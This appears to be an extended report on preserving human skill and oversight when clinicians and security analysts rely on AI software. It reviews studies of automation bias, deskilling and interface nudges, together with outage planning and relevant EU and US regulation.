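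By the same calculation, losing a skill does more harm in cases that the AI gets wrong. If clinicians forgot how to diagnose 100 cases that the AI gets right, they would make about 36 extra errors, because the AI's answer would often correct them. If the AI got those cases wrong, nobody would be left to correct it, and there would be about 65 extra errors. A hospital therefore has most reason to preserve skill with the patients and conditions that its software handles badly. Somebody has to judge cases independently of the software to identify them.

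Human checks are better suited to some tasks than to choosing between two diagnoses. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings for physician-revised AI drafts were 4 or higher, compared with 65% for texts by physicians alone and 53% for texts by AI alone. A physician revising a draft can keep the good sentences and replace the bad ones. The ratings do not measure whether the texts helped patients' families.

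Using a formula to combine the judgements of AI and clinicians may also help. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, a system that averaged the AI's probability with a senior clinician's confidence was 98.1% accurate, compared with 96.8% for the clinicians alone. The AI alone averaged 97% across several datasets, so that figure is not exactly comparable. The clinicians judged the scans themselves and did not have to decide whether to trust the AI.

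Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School instead proposes that AI read the cases on which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, with AI advice only when they are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises his team's study of 227 radiologists, whose average accuracy did not improve with AI because they gave its advice too little weight. Dividing the cases would prevent many errors in which clinicians wrongly overrule the AI. But no clinician would see the cases on which the AI was confidently wrong, and clinicians would lose practice on ordinary cases.

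*Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, a summary of an article by Rodman and Zwaan, suggests testing whether a clinician and AI together perform better than the clinician alone. That test is right for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but the hospital also needs to compare the pair with the AI alone to decide whether clinicians should check the AI's output.

### Attacks that are too fast for people

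Part of the argument for letting a manual skill go in security is that defenders may have no time to respond by hand if attackers automate their work. Suppose an attack takes ten minutes from the first login with a stolen password to the encryption of an organisation's files. An analyst who opened the alert immediately and took the usual 45 minutes to investigate it would finish too late. So would one who worked twice as fast, so practice at manual investigation would not provide a fallback against this attack.

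The argument applies only to attacks that are too fast for people to stop. The invented security operations centre (SOC) from earlier faces 30 real attacks a month. Perhaps 10 of them finish within minutes, while in the other 20 the intruder spends days looking for valuable files. Without software, even excellent analysts could not investigate the 10 fast attacks in time to stop them, but their skill could decide the outcome of the other 20. Tests of how fast AI can break into a simulated network would not show how many attacks are fast or slow, because real attackers may have reasons to go slowly and real networks have different defences.

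Fast attacks also require a fallback that doesn't depend on an analyst acting within ten minutes. An organisation can set its most important computers to disconnect if the detection software stops, and keep copies of its files where an intruder cannot reach them. It still needs people who can set up these measures and restore the systems afterwards. Repairs after CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, depended on technicians.

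Security software that acts fast enough to stop a ten-minute attack can also lock a hospital's staff out of their accounts before an analyst can object. Because the analyst cannot approve each action in time, people have to decide beforehand what the software may do and review afterwards what it did. Somebody still has to be able to read the raw records during that review to tell a real intrusion from a false alarm and to know which accounts are safe to unlock.

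## Ways to keep people able to check and replace the system

Organisations can change how AI software presents its advice, give staff practice without it, and prepare for outages. Researchers have mostly tested changes in presentation, usually in one session with written cases. They have hardly tested whether practice prevents loss of skill from using AI, and most experience of outages comes from ordinary IT systems.

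### Recording one's own answer first

Software can hold back its advice until the person has recorded an answer. A radiologist then has to search the whole mammogram before seeing the software's marks. The hospital also gets a record of independent judgements, which it can compare with the software's output to detect a fall in accuracy. Holding back advice takes extra time and doesn't suit every system. During a colonoscopy, the box marking a growth has to appear while the growth is on screen, and a security analyst cannot judge an alert that software has already closed.

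In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before they saw GPT-4's analysis scored 3.0 percentage points lower than those who saw it first. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who answered first scored 8.9 points lower (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They also took 57 seconds longer per case, which was not a statistically significant difference. It rose to 92 seconds, and became significant, when the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions.

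This is weak evidence against having people answer before they see the software's advice. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so its advice was mostly good, and the researchers planted no errors in it. Holding advice back should help most when the advice is wrong. In the model of checking, holding it back may reduce the share of wrong advice people accept but increase the share of right advice they reject. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong, so a proper test would have people answer before seeing the advice in some cases and after seeing it in others, with both right and wrong advice in each group.

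Physicians who make a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestions do not always stand by it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some physicians made their own diagnosis first, and others used the AI while they were still working out the case. Accuracy improved substantially with both methods, but physicians who had started with a correct diagnosis sometimes gave it up for a wrong suggestion.

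### Prompts that force people to think

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts people who are about to accept advice and makes them think about it. For example, software can prompt them to name an alternative diagnosis, explain why the advice might be wrong, or give their own answer before seeing the advice.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which asking people why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explanations did. The prompts that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of prompt failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The prompts did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* cites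 research suggesting that such prompts can make automation bias worse, and mentions that physicians tire of constant alerts.

A prompt that appears with every recommendation may soon become routine, like the logs that Bainbridge's plant operators kept. One way to avoid this is to prompt people only when they disagree with the software. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) tested such prompts on 96 Chinese physicians in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis, they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their own answer if the two differed. The groups read different statements about who was responsible for the result and saw reminders during the cases.

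| What physicians read about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| The physician and the AI's developers are equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Responsibility varies, with reminders when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Reminders given when there was a disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no measurable difference. Many hospital policies that say the clinician remains responsible for the decision do little more than this.

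The groups were small, and the cases came from a licensing examination. Liu and Wu also planted no errors, so the improvement may have come from physicians accepting more good advice rather than rejecting more bad advice. Reminders triggered by disagreement cannot help when the physician and the AI agree on the same wrong diagnosis.

### Showing how far to trust the advice

Software can also display how likely its advice is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, tested this on 72 physicians with training in AI. It follows up the trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians scored lower with partly flawed advice. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberately inserted, clinically significant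 errors.

Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, and the other half also saw two cues. The first cue, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a numerical rating with a coloured light beside each recommendation. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

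The ratings came from three large language models (LLMs), not from doctors or from ChatGPT's record on similar patients. According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and their average would set the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was higher but below 100%, and green that all three models were completely confident. GPT-5.1 had also produced the advice being rated.

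The trial is good evidence that the two cues together improved physicians' answers to these cases. No group saw only one cue, so the accuracy figure, which is very easy to display, might account for much of the improvement. The published difference covers all six cases, so if the cues helped only with the three flawed recommendations, they raised scores on those by about 15 points.

The lights may work less well on the mistakes an LLM makes by itself. The researchers deliberately put the errors into ChatGPT's advice, and another LLM may easily recognise such errors. Different LLMs often make the same mistakes, and the lights may not turn red for those. If an LLM gave 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the lights turned red for 10% of the 900 right ones, there would be 90 false alarms.

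| | Raters recognise most errors | Raters share most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations with a red light | 80 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations without a red light | 20 | 70 |
| All recommendations without a red light | 830 | 880 |
| Chance that advice without a red light is wrong | 2.4% | 8.0% |

A physician who checked only the advice marked with a red light would do well in the first situation. In the second, advice without a red light would be wrong almost as often as the LLM's advice overall, which is wrong 10% of the time, and the physician would not be checking it. Physicians could also come to depend on the lights, which are themselves an assisting system, so a hospital that used them would need to record how often wrong advice appeared without a red light.

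### Whether explanations help

An explanation could let a clinician spot a mistake in the software's reasoning, or make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no LLM, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice, including any mistakes, each in a different format.

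| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' improvement over no LLM | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
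| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues say this is because the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was right, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation, though the comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each format.

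Some of the improvement came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step than when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the format had no significant effect among cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference.

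Radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses usually followed its first suggestion even when it was wrong, although a list seems to invite doctors to compare alternatives. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 found that AI explanations could do harm, mainly to people without medical training (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). In the study, primary care physicians and members of the public judged pictures of skin conditions with different kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, the public's accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and by 14.6% with the AI's answer alone. Explanations also often made people more confident in wrong answers.

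The physicians resisted wrong explanations better. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the AI's answer alone, but the difference was not significant. Explanations also brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. This could help patients even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order another test.

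The results may be mixed partly because some explanations take more effort to check than others. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. If so, a paragraph about why a login looks harmless would not help a security analyst much, because the analyst would have to find the records to check it. A link to the record of the employee's flight booking might help more. Nobody has tested this in a security operations centre (SOC).

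### Practice without AI

These changes may help people use the skill they have, but do not necessarily preserve it. The colonoscopy researcher Yuichi Mori told Lenharo in June 2026, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." Scheduled work without AI, simulation, manual flying and planted test images are plausible remedies, but researchers have not shown that any of them prevents deskilling caused by AI.

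#### Scheduled days without the software

A clinic could switch off computer-aided detection (CADe) on certain days so that doctors stay in practice at finding adenomas on their own. Patients who come on those days would be more likely to have an adenoma missed. If CADe raises the adenoma detection rate by 4.2 percentage points, and a clinic does 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without it, doctors would miss adenomas in about two of those 50 patients that CADe would have helped them find and treat.

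The benefit of practising without CADe depends on how often doctors have to work without it for other reasons. If practice completely prevented a loss of 6 points, it would make up for its drawbacks only if at least 35 other colonoscopies in every 1,000 were unaided. A clinic where CADe almost never fails would do better to postpone colonoscopies during an outage than to practise for one, although its doctors might still need their skill to notice what CADe misses.

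Regular days without CADe may not be enough to maintain doctors' unaided performance. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without CADe after it was introduced, and their unaided results still got worse. The doctors at the Japanese centre also alternated between working with and without it, but their unaided results did not get worse. If the Polish doctors were trying less hard on unaided days, adding more of those days might not help, but showing doctors their unaided results might.

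A radiology clinic can give radiologists practice at reading scans unaided while every patient still benefits from the software. It can hide the software's marks until the radiologist has recorded a reading, then show them and allow changes. The radiologist gets immediate feedback on each disagreement. This takes longer, so a clinic might do it for one scan in ten. It would preserve the habit of searching independently only if radiologists took the first reading seriously despite knowing that help would follow.

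#### Simulation and test cases

Practice on recorded or invented cases carries no risk to patients. A hospital can include rare diseases and software errors that a doctor might not meet for years, and can give everyone the same test. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* suggests using LLMs to write large numbers of realistic cases, so hospitals can test how clinicians respond to an AI before it reaches patients. The study did this with trainee radiologists, but used descriptions instead of images. Such cases can test decisions about what to do next, but not whether someone can see a faint tumour.

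People may also try harder in a simulator than at work. If they do, good scores are evidence that they still have the skill, but not that they use it every day. Hospitals need to know both, but a doctor who has the skill and doesn't regularly use it could at least take over after an obvious failure.

#### Manual flying

Aviation has dealt with automated control for decades. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026) suggests that surgeons should keep practising without robots, just as pilots still practise manual landings. Airline pilots train for emergencies in simulators and must pass regular checks there. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable.

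American rules require most private pilots to complete a flight review with an instructor every two years, but the review is much less demanding than an airline's checks. Davenport (2025) slightly overstates the difference in *Deskilling Healthcare* by saying that private pilots have no recurrent training.

Practising landings may not preserve the skills that pilots are most likely to lose. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments were mostly intact, even though they reported little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation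 was on did better at these tasks.

The study tested only 16 pilots and had no measurements from before they used automation. If its pattern holds in medicine, an experienced doctor may keep the skill of steering a colonoscope for longer than the skill of recognising that CADe has stopped marking flat growths. A security analyst's work consists mostly of mental tasks like the second.

The analogy with pilots also breaks down because practising without automation is riskier for patients than for airline passengers. A pilot can fly by hand in good weather at hardly any risk, since a colleague and an autopilot are ready to take over, but a doctor who practises without computer-aided detection (CADe) may miss an adenoma.

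#### Planted images

Airports project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, which gives screeners practice as well as testing them. Screeners see threats far more often than they otherwise would, and learn at once whether they missed one. Hospitals could adapt this by inserting old mammograms with known cancers into a radiologist's normal work. Some of these mammograms should show cancers that the software failed to mark, because a radiologist could find the marked ones just by following the marks.

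Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year and the hospital adds one planted cancer for every 100 mammograms. After a year, the hospital would have 50 results. If the radiologist found 70% of the planted cancers, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The hospital could detect a fall as large as the 32 points that Taib and colleagues found, but not a small one.

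The extra reading would take only about 1% more time, but the hospital would also need a supply of suitable images and a reliable way to keep them out of patients' records. Radiologists who know that some cancers are planted may call more healthy women back for tests. A SOC can stage attacks in a similar way, but analysts may disconnect real computers before they learn that the attack was a test.

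### What hospitals do now

The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires staff to be able to do a task without AI before they may use AI for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. This directly addresses never-skilling. It would do less against deskilling unless the hospital retested staff later, since someone who can do the task in 2026 may lose the skill by 2030.

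Banner Health applies a set of checks to each AI tool before trainees may use it (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). Premier Health in Ohio teaches its physicians how the algorithms work and when they might fail (Becker's Hospital Review, *Ohio health system spreads AI literacy to physicians*). Teaching is cheap and probably worthwhile, but physicians in both Pakistani trials had already had such training, and the cues still improved their scores in the second.

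A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in April proposed that doctors at each hospital meet as often as weekly to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. Reviewing every patient thoroughly would be hard. If AI contributed to the care of 500 patients a week, spending one minute on each would take more than eight hours. A meeting could instead examine a random sample more carefully, along with the cases in which doctors and the AI disagreed.

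Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, doubts that hospitals should rely so heavily on human checks. He told a panel that people are terrible at watching over algorithms, that there are not enough people to do it, and that "banking on humans in the loop as that bulwark is not sustainable" (Becker's Health IT, 2026). If he is right, hospitals also need ways to find errors that do not depend on a clinician noticing each one.

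### Preparing for failure

#### Drills

In a *downtime drill*, staff work for a few hours as if the software had stopped. The hospital can find out how long they take to notice the outage and how quickly work piles up. The drill should include people who joined after the software arrived.

A hospital can protect patients during a drill by keeping the software running but hiding its output from the staff taking part. A colleague watches the output and steps in if they miss something dangerous. Afterwards, the hospital can compare the staff's decisions with the hidden output to measure how well they work unaided. Similarly, a security operations centre could have one team work from raw alerts while another uses the full system.

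Drills take working time, and a short one can be falsely reassuring. Staff may cope for four hours by working faster and postponing whatever can wait. They could not have kept that up for the 16 weeks that laboratory services in London took to recover from the 2024 ransomware attack.

#### Reserve staff

The SOC that automates 90% of its 3,000 daily alerts leaves 300 for its analysts, so their load rises to ten times the normal one in an outage. To limit it to four times, the SOC would have to employ enough analysts for 750 alerts a day, two and a half times as many. Few organisations would pay for the extra analysts in case the software fails.

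The extra analysts would be easier to justify if they did useful work on ordinary days. They could investigate a sample of the alerts that the software has closed, which would keep their skills in use and reveal some of its mistakes. During an outage, they could stop this work and join the other analysts. An organisation could also train people from other departments to help, but they would need regular practice. Neighbouring hospitals can save money by sharing reserve staff, but they may not have enough if the same failure hits all of them at once.

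#### Staged updates

If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty rule to 1% of its customers first, the rule might have disabled about 80,000 computers instead of 8 million. But staged updates to security software leave some customers without the protection of a new detection rule for longer, so a supplier may reasonably release urgent rules faster than other changes.

Staged release works less well against errors that don't crash anything. In the Norwegian comparison of two versions of a mammography product, 35 of 937 cancers lost their top score after the update. A clinic that screened 1,000 women a week, about six of them with cancer, would see one such case roughly once a month, and nobody there would know that the old version had scored it higher. To catch these errors, the clinic or supplier has to run both versions on the same images for a while and examine the cases where they differ.

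#### A second supplier

A second product can take over when the first one fails, but only if the two do not depend on the same things. The radiology program needs four parts to work, so a spare copy of the AI model would reduce downtime only from about 35 hours a year to 26, because a failure in any of the other three parts could still stop both products. Similarly, a second security product would help little if a single fault could crash the Windows computers that run both.

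A second supplier is most useful when a company or government withdraws a model, as happened at the US health department. But the organisation has to test the second product, choose its thresholds and teach staff its common errors in advance. Running both products all the time is more expensive, but staff could then examine the cases where the two disagree.

#### Independent audits

An audit is meant to find errors that don't show up in the hospital's normal records. One inexpensive method is to test the software after every update on a fixed set of old scans with known outcomes. This would reveal a change in the software, but not a problem with a new scanner, because all the scans in the set came from the old scanner.

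To find that kind of problem, someone has to read a sample of new scans without seeing the software's output. In the earlier example, a new scanner caused the software to miss 40 of 100 cases a year instead of 10. A random sample of 500 unflagged scans would then contain about two missed cases, with a 12% chance of containing none. A sample of 2,000 would contain eight or nine instead of the usual two. That difference would be clear, but experts would have to read a fifth of the year's scans to detect it.

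An outside auditor has less reason than the supplier to choose a flattering measure. The choice can greatly change the result: Epic and the University of Michigan reached very different results for the same sepsis model because they defined sepsis differently. Many hospitals do not monitor their software closely. Ashish Atreja, president of the health AI company GenServe.AI, says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that most organisations have no way to monitor their models continuously. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but researchers have also reported that hospitals rarely re-evaluate clinical AI.

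### What the law requires

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

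These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for uses listed in the act, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and a year later for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including many medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Much of the software in a SOC will probably not be subject to these duties, because the act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

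Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, but it sets no test of how well that person performs. A supplier might try to meet the requirement on automation bias with a warning and a training course. Awareness alone is weak protection, judging by the physicians who followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Regulators could still interpret "effectively" as requiring suppliers to show, in trials with planted errors, that overseers catch a reasonable share of them. The article is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It generally requires two people to confirm a match made by these systems, but it sets no standard for how accurate those people must be.

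#### The FDA's guidance on decision support

In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on when clinical decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review its recommendations, and it must not be intended as the primary basis for their decisions. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so computer-aided detection (CADe) software is still a medical device.

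To qualify, a supplier should explain what the software is for, which data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and what its limits are. The guidance covers whether doctors have the information to check a recommendation, but not whether they do check it or find the errors. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists could read GPT-4's reasoning in full and still followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses.

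The FDA also said it would generally not enforce its device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Previously, it had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. The radiologists who saw lists were the most likely to follow wrong advice, although a list might be expected to encourage more independent thought. Requiring tests of how people perform with the software would be a better safeguard than a rule about the format of its advice.

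#### Continuity under HIPAA and NIS2

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main American law on the privacy of medical records. Its Security Rule requires hospitals to back up electronic patient data and to have plans for restoring it and for operating in an emergency. The emergency plan must keep the data secure while essential processes continue, but it does not have to show that doctors can read scans without AI. Testing the plans is "addressable" under the rule, meaning that a hospital may use an alternative or leave testing out if it documents why testing would not be reasonable.

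Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, comes closer to testing people because it requires participating hospitals to practise their emergency plans twice a year. But a hospital can choose to practise for a flood or a fire rather than a system failure, and one of the two exercises can be a discussion around a table.

The EU's NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity at larger hospitals and many other important organisations, including companies that run security services for others. It requires them to train staff and to plan for business continuity, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. They must also have procedures for assessing whether their security measures work. An authority could reasonably ask for the results of a drill under this duty, but the directive does not specify a drill or set a standard for how well staff must perform without an automated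 system.

#### Liability and tests of performance

Courts may judge a clinician's performance after a patient is harmed. In a commentary on American malpractice law, Physicians Practice (2026) argues that juries are unlikely to excuse a clinician because the AI recommended a treatment, particularly if the clinician did not exercise independent judgement. The threat of a lawsuit may make some doctors check more carefully, but telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not make them more accurate in Liu and Wu's experiment. Lawsuits can also address only errors that somebody discovers.

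EU rules require airport screeners who operate X-ray equipment to pass a standardised image interpretation test to be certified, and to have regular training and testing afterwards. A comparable rule could require radiologists to read a set of scans with known results without AI, to test whether they could take over from the software. It could also require them to read a second set using software that misses some of the cancers, to test whether they could check it.
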